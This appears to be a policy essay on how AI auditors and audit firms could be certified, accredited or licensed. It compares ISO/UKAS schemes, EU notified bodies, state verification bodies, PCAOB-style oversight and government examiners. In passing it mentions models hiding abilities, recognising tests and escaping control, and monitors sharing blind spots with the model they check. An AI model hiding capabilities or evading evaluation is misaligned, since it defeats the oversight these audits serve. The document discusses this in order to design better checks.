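Every auditor must understand AI, management systems and the principles of auditing. Team members can divide knowledge of the particular technology among themselves, but together they must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible.

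Team leaders need more experience. They must have taken part in every stage of at least three audits, supervised by someone who has already conducted three audits of AI management systems. Few people could have met that condition in 2025, so ISO allowed a transition period that seems to run to the end of 2027. Until then, three information-security audits can replace the AI ones, so a person could lead an accredited AI audit without ever having worked on one.

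The firm thus in effect licenses its own staff, and the accreditor checks its decisions. This is quicker than licensing by a public board and easier to adapt to each job, but it means the firm judges people it needs for paying work. None of these requirements includes experience testing a frontier model, so a data-protection specialist with one year of AI-related work and the right audit training could qualify.

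The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. A certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can't do their internal audits either, even under another name. Under the general standard for certifiers, an employee who has advised a client should also stay off its audit for two years, and the same gap applies in some other cases.

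Certifiers must carry insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. They can't outsource the audit to another firm, though they can bring in individual experts. Before starting, they must ask what the client intends to withhold, such as source code or raw data. If they can't do an adequate audit without that material, they must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until both sides agree on access.

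### The UKAS programme

In 2025 the British government thought it was too early to rely on accreditation, but UKAS was already running a pilot for certifiers of AI management systems. In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven firms were close to finishing and another 12 were working through their applications. It was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India, and had set up a technical committee to decide what good certification looked like.

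BSI was the first to gain accreditation, in November 2025, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported. The Dutch accreditor also approved it, and BSI (2026) announced in March that the American accreditor ANAB had followed. UKAS has since accredited other firms from the first group, including LRQA and, as Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported, ISOQAR. The pilot is now over. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, applications remain open and UKAS's ordinary operations team handles them.

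BSI, Britain's national standards body, brought together the British experts who helped to write ISO/IEC 42006. When it published the standard, BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and pointed out that many of the firms selling AI assurance in Britain were AI developers themselves. The worry is reasonable, but BSI also sells the accredited certificates that it recommends as the solution.

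In August 2026 UKAS also accredited PECB, a training and certification company, to certify individuals who implement and audit AI management systems. PECB (2026) says it was the first organisation to receive this accreditation from UKAS. A year earlier, DSIT had complained in its roadmap that no UKAS-accredited organisation offered a certificate for AI assessors. PECB now offers one, but it covers management systems and not the testing of models.

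### Notified bodies in the EU

The European Union's AI Act gives some accredited firms a legal role as "notified bodies", organisations that member states designate to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A firm applies to a national authority, usually with a certificate from the national accreditor. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm has a certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence.

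Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The firm, its senior managers and its assessors can't take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that would compromise their judgement. They may still use such systems where their own work requires it. The firm also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

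A European notified body must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant AI systems and data. If it uses contractors, it must have enough expertise in-house to judge their work. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, can cite people it used to employ.

But European legislators gave notified bodies a fairly small job. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers check their own compliance. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. General-purpose models come under a separate part of the Act, so notified bodies have no role in approving a new frontier model.

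### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that a state approves to assess AI systems. The idea's main promoter is Fathom, a non-profit that says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are separate. The state would set the safety outcomes, and competing IVOs would work out how to test for them. This could suit AI because methods change faster than laws.

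California's SB 813 was originally much bolder. According to CalMatters, the 2025 text would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. Once designated, an organisation could have certified models and withdrawn the certificates of those that stopped meeting its requirements.

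Developers would have had a strong reason to take part. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

Legislators removed most of this. A later draft would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, which a California Assembly analysis describes as a legal minimum and a more demanding level based on emerging best practice. The final law dropped both the commission and the legal presumption, which was the main reason for a developer to hire an approved firm. The law still provides for voluntary designation of firms by the Government Operations Agency and for working groups on standards, and it requires IVOs to report each year to the agency and the legislature.

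That may change. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released a roadmap for implementing the new laws. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), presents it as the next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Fathom (2026) said the roadmap reflected many of its own recommendations.

Other states have been cautious too. In April 2026, Virginia's governor signed the bill ordering a study of IVOs, after it passed 84–14 in one chamber and 40–0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut legislators passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot. According to Fathom, IVOs there would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. A Minnesota bill went further and proposed a state licence for IVOs.

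The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would make outside verification part of federal law. Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework of its kind so far, but it had not become law by early December.

### How the PCAOB oversees audit firms

American financial auditing has gone much further than any of these AI schemes. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. Before then, the profession had largely policed itself, with firms reviewing one another.

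A firm can't audit a company listed on an American stock exchange unless it registers with the PCAOB. In its application, it names the listed companies it audits and states what they paid it for auditing and for other services. It also describes its quality controls, lists the accountants who work on these audits and discloses certain legal proceedings against itself or its staff. It must agree to cooperate with the board's requests for documents and testimony. Once registered, it must file a report with the board every year.

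The board uses registration to identify the firms in the market and inspection to check whether they do good work. It conducts annual inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms with listed clients at least every three years.

Inspectors review some of the firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky and a few chosen at random, and concentrate on the difficult parts rather than repeating the whole audit. They read the working papers and ask the team why it accepted a figure or skipped a test. They also look at how the firm is run, including how it trains staff, takes on clients and rewards partners. An inspector who looked at only one report might miss that a partner earns more by keeping clients happy than by doing careful audits.

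The board then publishes a report listing audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time. Firms therefore have a reason to act quickly, but clients may never learn what was wrong.

The board gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, based mainly on their size, so it doesn't rely on auditors choosing to pay for its approval. But UKAS and other accreditors charge the firms they accredit, and a strict one could lose income if firms can go elsewhere, as BSI did when it collected approvals from three countries.

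An AI version of the PCAOB could work in much the same way, with inspectors reading the transcripts of an evaluation, rerunning a sample of the tests and asking why the team stopped when it did. Several writers have proposed such a board. Its job would be harder than the PCAOB's because financial inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards, while AI inspectors would often have to decide for themselves what the team should have done.

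### A certified company with a dangerous model

The biggest problem with accredited certification is that it may provide very little evidence about whether a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company runs its AI work. A developer could identify the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon, set a generous limit on how much risk to accept, record the decision properly and release the model, and an auditor could still find the process in good order. ISO partly acknowledges this limitation, since every certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

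This is less of a problem for the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. An accredited certifier's methods suit that task fairly well. But the same criticism applies to the Illinois law, because a developer can comply with a weak framework and even an excellent auditor will report that it has complied.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point to two more gaps in ISO/IEC 42006. The standard covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the developer could have altered the logs the auditor relies on or whether the auditor's AI tools run on the same model as the system under audit. If the tools do run on the same model, they may share the system's blind spots.

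Suppose the developer's system and the auditor's AI tool each miss a fault with probability *p*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% when *ρ* is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1, in which case the audit adds nothing. Running more copies of the tool helps little, since when *ρ* is 0.5 any number of them is worth at most two independent ones. This is already a practical problem, because METR's investigation for the Hugging Face case used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An accreditor could reduce the problem by requiring people to repeat the most important checks themselves.

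Accreditors can also assess laboratories, which gives supporters of accreditation a good reply to the complaint about management systems. ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for organisations that test things such as drinking water or the strength of steel. A laboratory gains accreditation for particular tests by showing that each method is fit for its purpose, that its staff can carry it out, and that it understands how uncertain the results are. It also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can, often by testing identical samples.

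Much of this would carry over to AI. An accreditor could approve a laboratory to measure how often a model completes a defined set of hacking tasks. Several laboratories could test the same model, and a large difference between their results would show that at least one was doing something wrong. The laboratories would also have to report the uncertainty in their results. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

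That calculation assumes the laboratory got the model to try its best. A laboratory that tests steel can check its method on a sample of known strength, but nobody has a frontier model whose dangerous abilities are known for certain. Several laboratories could also agree because they all used the same weak prompts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

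Researchers can partly test a laboratory by training a model to hide an ability and checking whether the laboratory finds it. Accreditors can also grant a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory update its methods without applying again each time. An AI testing laboratory would need this because a test that worked on last year's model may be too easy for the next one, or the next one may recognise it. But a flexible scope means trusting the laboratory's judgement about new methods, and the accreditor would need its own virologists and security researchers to tell when that judgement is poor. Laboratories and developers are already competing to hire them.

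## The case for requiring both, and the case for neither yet

Some people want to require both accreditation for firms and licenses for assessors, because an accredited firm can put a weak assessor in charge and a licensed assessor can work for a firm that hides bad findings. Others think it is too early to require either, because there is no settled view yet of what a good assessor needs to know. Another option is to have government staff do the most sensitive work.

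### Credentials for people and firms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for combining individual licensing with firm accreditation. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a research institute that promotes audits of frontier developers. The paper's 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably be early candidates for accreditation.

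Individuals would begin with a basic credential covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. Firms could earn accreditation by employing people with these credentials and running an effective quality management system.

People without a credential could still work on audits, but only in limited roles such as technical analysis. A graduate student might run a set of hacking tests, for example, while a credentialed colleague interprets the results. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to recruit academics, who have many of the right skills and could use the extra income. They suggest a similar compromise for people who have recently left a frontier developer. If a long ban would exclude too many experts, these people could do narrow technical work as subcontractors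 but not lead the audit. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including the subcontractors' work.

Brundage and colleagues call all of this "accreditation", although the tiers for individuals are certificates. They want the AI evaluation field to set up the programme itself. Anyone could still do the work without the credential unless a government or customer required it. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for instance, that government buyers could require firms to be accredited.

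Much of the force would come from a separate non-profit, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees financial audit firms. It would write standards for frontier auditors, subject to final government approval, and check whether auditors met them. It could revoke their credentials, and fine them or refer them for enforcement over serious violations. It could also pay higher salaries than the civil service. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would catch things that a review of the working papers would miss, but the developer would have to open its systems twice, and the model might have changed in between.

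To protect the body from capture, Brundage and colleagues want it to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also want several governments to be able to appoint and remove board members. Giving governments that role may be hard to combine with the PCAOB model, because Congress gives the PCAOB its power to punish American auditors and an American agency appoints its members. Congress might not give similar powers to a board that foreign governments help to choose.

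### Where people and firms both need approval

Accounting and security testing have had two-level systems for years. The two fields' systems differ in what each level requires and in what happens when a key person leaves.

| Scheme | What the person needs | What the firm needs | If a key person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of American listed companies | A state licence, after accounting studies, a four-part exam and supervised experience | A state permit and PCAOB registration | The firm assigns another licensed partner, and the one who left keeps the licence |
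| Statutory audits in the EU | National approval, after at least three years of practical training and an exam | National approval, with approved auditors or firms holding most of the votes and most board seats | Another approved auditor must sign, and the firm can lose its approval if approved auditors lose their majority |
| CHECK security tests in the UK | For a team leader, security clearance and proof of advanced testing skills | Government approval and at least one team leader | A firm with no team leader left can't do CHECK work |
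| Payment-card security assessments | Security and audit certificates, training, an exam and yearly requalification | Approval from the card industry's council, insurance and quality controls | The person can't assess until another approved company takes them on |

In American accounting, personal licences and firm registration overlap usefully. The PCAOB registers firms but can also bar an individual from working on listed companies' audits at any registered firm, so a partner can't escape a ban by moving to a competitor. Some states also set extra conditions for signing audit reports. California, for example, requires 500 hours of experience in audits and similar work.

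The EU's 2006 Audit Directive goes further by regulating who controls an audit firm. Approved auditors or audit firms must hold a majority of the voting rights, which makes it harder for outside investors to take over and push for easier audits. A similar rule for AI would probably exclude many assessment firms, since investors may own most of a start-up and a non-profit has no owners.

The National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, a scheme for firms that test the security of British government systems and critical infrastructure. CHECK is probably the closest match to frontier AI evaluation, because the work is technical, often secret, and depends on the tester's ingenuity. If a small firm's only team leader resigns, the firm has to stop CHECK work until it finds another.

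Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard set up the council that runs the payment-card scheme, and they can impose its rules without a statute, through their contracts with banks and shops. Frontier developers' customers and insurers could do something similar without waiting for legislators. But a payment-card assessor's qualification is valid only while they work for an approved employer, so it protects someone who quits over a dishonest report much less than a personal licence would.

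Approving both firms and individuals doesn't guarantee good work. EY and its German partners had the required approvals during the years they signed off the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company, but about €1.9 billion of the company's supposed cash probably never existed. In September 2013 an approved assessor found that the American retailer Target complied with the card industry's rules. About two months later, hackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from the retailer.

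Requiring both also reduces the number of people available. Suppose 100 people could competently lead a frontier assessment. If 60 of them have the personal credential when a law takes effect, and half of those work for an accredited firm, only 30 can lead assessments at first. That would still be plenty for the few companies that the Illinois law probably covers. The reduction would matter much more if every biologist and security researcher on the team needed a credential too, so the plan needs its limited roles for people without one.

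ISO/IEC 42006 already requires certifiers to check their auditors' training and experience, so supporters of accreditation alone could object that a separate licence would duplicate the work. But a certifier has an interest in passing auditors it needs for paid work. An outside examiner has less reason to be lenient, unless it also earns money from training the candidates.

### Too early for either

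Groves and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for waiting, although they support professionalising AI assurance and nearly all of their 15 interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation. The sample is small, and several interviewees had a stake in the answer.

Although the interviewees broadly agreed on what an assessor needs to know, Groves and colleagues could not find a coherent set of activities that counted as AI assurance. Some people from financial services thought "audit" should have a strict meaning, while others used the word because it was convenient and clients understood it. Interviewees generally thought a team of specialists would do better than one person with a little knowledge of everything, which makes it harder to decide what a single candidate should have to prove.

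Many interviewees suggested that their own organisation should run the exam. They agreed more widely that a government or national accreditor should back the scheme in some way. Groves and colleagues warn that without a trusted body, people with other motives could take control of the field.

The best assessors may not bother with a voluntary exam. One interviewee said that many people "in the trenches" already had the expertise and didn't need another certificate. If experienced people ignore the certificate and newcomers collect it, customers could come to see it as a sign of inexperience. A compulsory licence would solve this problem because the experts would need it too, but some of them might take a job at a developer instead of spending months preparing for an exam.

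Another worry is that the syllabus will go out of date quickly. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. That is one person's estimate, but even slower change would be a problem. If a quarter of the still-current material goes out of date each year and assessors renew their licences every five years, only about 24% of what they learned will be current at renewal.

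New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows the risk of settling on an audit method early. It requires a bias audit based on the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1, so it would look fair even though it was useless. Many interviewees thought the ratio was a poor measure of risk, and one pointed out that the law doesn't cover overall accuracy. Some still thought the law was worth having because it made audits more normal.

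NetChoice, a trade association whose members have included Google and Meta, opposed the Illinois audit requirement itself, arguing that the field was too immature. In May 2026, NetChoice (2026) told legislators that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The testimony, Bos's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), called the duty "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". In a June letter asking the governor to veto the bill, NetChoice added that the necessary certifying bodies did not exist either.

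The complaint about certified auditors is weak, because the Illinois Act requires "demonstrated competence" and not a certificate. The complaint about standards is much stronger. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the existing ones cover how to gather evidence and write a report, but not how much testing is enough to conclude that a model can't help someone build a bioweapon.

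Brundage and colleagues partly agree with NetChoice here. They write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier audits, but they point to AEF-1, which they call the first standard for frontier AI evaluation. It covers matters such as conflicts of interest, payment and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, so it could help an accreditor judge an evaluator's independence. An examiner would need something else to judge the quality of the evaluator's tests.

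According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*, the claim that audits are premature is weak because companies have until 2028 to prepare and the law will encourage people to develop expertise and standards. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to pay for the audits, endorsed the bill.

The history of accounting gives this reply some support. New York created the title of certified public accountant in 1896, and the American profession issued its first formal statement on auditing procedure in 1939, so credentials can come decades before detailed standards. But the profession wrote that statement after auditors had approved the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, without checking whether much of its stock existed. Accountants had been certified for more than 40 years without being required to make this fairly obvious check.

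Supporters of a combined system can also reply that an exam in general skills, such as experimental design, should go out of date more slowly than one on this year's hacking tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit standards to set lasting goals and let the practices change. But the exam could become too general to be useful. Someone could pass it and still be unable to get a model to show what it can do, while customers take the credential as proof that they can.

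### Government examiners

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked which parts of an AI audit a government should do itself. They studied nine auditing systems:

- financial accounts
- financial securities
- aviation
- medical software
- radio devices
- large online platforms
- cybersecurity in nuclear power
- cybersecurity at defence contractors
- cybersecurity in the electricity grid

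They scored the industries from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven conditions, including possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Governments tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were high and uncertain, checking was costly, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged about 2.7, aviation 2.4 and accounting 1.4.

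Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.9. The range is so wide that it includes six of the nine systems, from cybersecurity at defence contractors to cybersecurity in nuclear power. But even its lower end is above the score for accounting, which tied for lowest. This counts against copying the PCAOB, because it suggests that the financial auditing model would leave too much AI auditing in private hands.

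These scores support only limited conclusions. Stein and colleagues measured public concern by counting Google News results, for example, and used the length of ISO standards as one sign of how well people understood a risk. They also compared how governments divide the work without measuring how well each arrangement performs. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage in aviation, but the US Federal Aviation Administration also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators strongly criticised the agency's oversight.

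From the nine cases, Stein and colleagues derive three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, based on the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
2. If it is less critical, work out how many audits the industry needs and who has the staff, skills and access to do them, or could build these efficiently.
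3. Choose the type of auditor that fits those needs.

For advanced AI, they would have public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, such as those for national security risks. These tests often need "white-box" access, which lets an assessor study a model's internal workings, or more limited "gray-box" access. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and simpler "black-box" tests, in which the assessor sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

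Private auditors in this system would still need to meet some kind of entry requirement. Stein and colleagues want governments to accredit auditors' expertise and set quality standards, with consequences for failure. They also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for busy periods. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, co-wrote both their paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the two plans are largely compatible. They differ mainly on whether private assessors should do the most sensitive tests.

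Staffing is a serious obstacle to the public option. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States could need hundreds of public staff for AI audits, including up to a dozen people to collect evidence on a single threat. They based part of the estimate on staffing in other industries, scaled to a generative AI market worth $25 billion in 2024. The result ranges from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, depending on the industry. They describe the numbers as rough, and the market has grown a great deal since then.

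The main federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had an appropriation of only $15 million in June 2026, according to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026). If each employee costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover 50 people, enough to put 12 on each of four threats with almost nothing left for computing power. A House draft that month would have authorised $100 million a year, enough for about 330 people at the same cost, and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also recommends special hiring powers and steady funding for a stronger CAISI.

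Even the House draft left part of the job to auditors outside government. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would certify independent verification organisations to audit whether developers met the bill's transparency requirements.

The SAFE AI Act would give government testers a much larger role. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, and Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". They released the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. It remains a discussion draft, and Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording.

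*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two competing proposals, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would give CAISI some time to hire, though perhaps not enough to build expert teams in several fields.

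A government that employs its own examiners still has to decide who is fit to assess and who should be in charge. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, examiners usually train for several years and pass an exam before they receive a commission. CAISI might need something like a personal licence for its own examiners, even if it never required one from private assessors.

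### How long to wait

Supporters of public testing can argue that a private credential doesn't solve the problem of secrecy. A firm's biologists may be excellent, but they can't properly test for a weapons risk without seeing the classified information that explains it. Governments can grant security clearances to outsiders, as they do for CHECK, but those outsiders, unlike public examiners, may still depend on the developer for their fee.

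Brundage and colleagues, however, do not want to rely entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. They argue for a board with members from several countries partly because a single government could capture the overseer. An administration that wants its country's companies to win might prefer not to hear about a dangerous model, and it could pressure its own employees more easily than a foreign assessor.

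People who want to wait could accept public testing as a way to gather the evidence that licensing rules need. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar approach for AI systems in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to the bill text on congress.wiki, a later plan would use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Legislators could do the same for assessors by running the tests for a few years to see which skills matter before writing a licensing exam.

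The White House may not leave that much time. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Nobody could set up a sensible licensing exam in the few weeks before then. Developers will probably choose from the existing evaluation groups and accounting firms, and those assessors will gain experience that newcomers lack. When a licensing law passes, they may ask to skip the exam. New licensing laws have often exempted existing practitioners, but that would be a mistake here if nobody had checked their first audits.

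Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for regular public reports on audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These reports could help people judge when the field is ready. If auditors disagree, an examiner will have trouble saying which candidate is right.

Simple agreement can be misleading, though. Suppose two auditors each pass 90% of the companies they review. Even if they decided at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would pass a company in 81% of cases and both would fail it in 1%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

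*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the auditors agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If these two auditors agree in 90% of cases, kappa is only about 0.44. An exam based on judgements like theirs would partly test whether candidates happened to share the examiner's opinion.

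## Does quality follow the person or the firm

When two AI auditors reach different conclusions, the cause could be the auditors themselves or the firms that trained them and chose their methods. Licensing individuals should do more good than accrediting firms if auditors within the same firm differ widely in how careful they are, and less good if the main differences are between firms.

A check also has to be able to detect the differences. Suppose someone could score every assessor's work out of 100. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores and the results of an entry exam. If the exam turns away the bottom fifth of candidates, and both sets of results follow a bell curve, average quality rises by about

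0.35 × *r* × *σ*

The formula works for firms too. Suppose *σ* is 10 points for people and 5 for firms. If the correlation with good work is only 0.2 for the exam and 0.6 for an inspection of firms, the exam adds 0.7 points and the inspection adds 1.05. Accreditation would then do more good than licensing, even though people vary twice as much as firms.

Nobody has these figures for AI assessors. Financial auditing has far more data, but researchers can't observe audit quality directly there either. They rely on signs such as restatements (corrections to a company's published accounts) and abnormal accruals (accounting adjustments that look larger than the company's business would explain).

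Signs of audit quality can conflict. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that serious misstatements in the accounts of American listed companies had been fairly rare since 2007, compared with a common benchmark of 5%. Yet the chair of the PCAOB had complained of a 46% deficiency rate in inspections. Both can be true because an auditor can skip an important check on accounts that happen to be correct.

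### Differences between auditors

Chinese auditors must sign their reports by name, usually in pairs, so researchers can follow individuals from client to client. Gul, Wu and Yang did this in a 2013 study of 878 auditors, with 14,802 yearly observations of companies from 1998 to 2009. They tested how much knowing who had signed improved their predictions of audit quality. Huang's *The Effect of Individual Auditors on Audit Quality* reports that it raised the explanatory power of their models by 7% to 34%, depending on the measure. Choosing an aggressive auditor over a conservative one could shift a company's audited return on assets (its profit relative to what it owns) by as much as 2.6%.

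Predictably, partners and auditors who had worked at a large international firm tended to do better work. But auditors with graduate degrees tended to be more willing to accept flattering accounts. So did members of the Chinese Communist Party, perhaps because their connections protected them from punishment.

Firms don't assign auditors to clients at random, so some of the apparent difference between auditors may come from their clients. China's institutions are also unusual. British evidence is similar, though. *The Relative Importance of Auditor Characteristics Versus Client Factors* (Cameran, Campa and Francis, 2022) compared firms, offices and partners using listed British companies. All three mattered, partners most of all, and even partners in the same office differed significantly.

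This is probably the best evidence that quality follows the person. But when Cameran and colleagues replaced the partners' identities with public facts about them, those facts explained little. In the formula, *σ* was large for partners, but *r* was small for everything the researchers could look up. A good exam might detect skills that a public biography doesn't show, but a licence that mostly counts degrees and years of service might not select the better partners.

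In *Archival research on audit partners*, Hardies, Hossain and Chapple (2021) analysed Australian data and found that the partner characteristics with the biggest impact were industry specialisation and the client's importance to the partner. This too is a problem for licensing, because a general exam measures neither. They also warned that many studies look at one characteristic in isolation and may credit it with the effects of others.

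Specialists may matter more in AI, where some problems are very hard. Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli, in *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, modelled a market in which less qualified experts solve simple problems as well as anyone but do worse on difficult ones. If AI assessment is similar, an assessor's weakness could go unnoticed until they faced a difficult problem.

### Differences between firms

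Studies of firms usually compare the Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) with smaller competitors, or large offices with small ones. *Big 4 Office Size and Audit Quality* (Francis and Yu, 2009) covers 6,568 yearly observations of American companies audited by 285 Big Four offices. Larger offices were more likely to warn that a client might not survive, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2010) also found that larger offices did better audits and charged higher fees, after allowing for the size of the national firm.

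A likely reason is that an auditor in a large office can ask a colleague who has seen the same problem before. Most AI evaluation groups would count as small offices by accounting standards, so they may lack this advantage in some specialties. But a group of 30 people who all test frontier models could easily have more relevant experience than an accounting office of 500.

Big firms may also look better partly because they attract different clients. A large, well-run company may have cleaner accounts whoever audits it. When Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang (2011) matched Big Four clients with similar clients of smaller firms, the differences in quality largely disappeared. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017) then tried many other reasonable ways of matching the companies and found a big-firm advantage in most of them. An AI accreditor should expect the same problem, because a firm whose clients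 are all careful developers will look excellent however well it audits them.

A firm can also lose quality when people below the lead auditor leave. *Individual Auditor Turnover and Audit Quality* used the résumés of more than 65,000 American auditors to measure turnover at each office. Offices with higher turnover had more restatements and were more likely to miss serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Most of the effect came from losing staff with four to eight years' experience. An accreditor could therefore ask how many experienced testers have left since its last visit.

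Firms also act on differences in quality among their own partners. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in research summarised in Chicago Booth's *2017–18 Year in Review*, found that low-quality audits led firms to move the partner off the client early. A well-run firm may therefore already do some of a disciplinary body's work, but it cannot stop a competitor from hiring the partner.

Some habits move with the person. *The Effect of Public Firm Audit Regulation on Private Firm Auditing* found that after China required more rigorous audit reports for listed companies, partners who audited those companies also became stricter with their private clients, to whom the rule didn't apply. Strict rules for frontier AI audits could similarly improve an assessor's other work.

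### What factory auditors report

Inspecting a factory resembles some AI assessments more than checking accounts does, because the inspector has to find things that the managers may be hiding. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One auditing company did all of them between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits, and found 6.5 per audit on average.

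Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories don't affect the comparison. The company told them it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its toughest auditors to the worst factories.

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more in-house training course (for the most-trained team member) | 0.14 more |
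| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No detectable effect |
| More of the team trained for a particular certification scheme | No detectable effect |

Experience also increased the number of violations reported, but by less with each additional year. The estimates imply that the number peaks when the team's longest-serving member has been at the company for roughly nine years.

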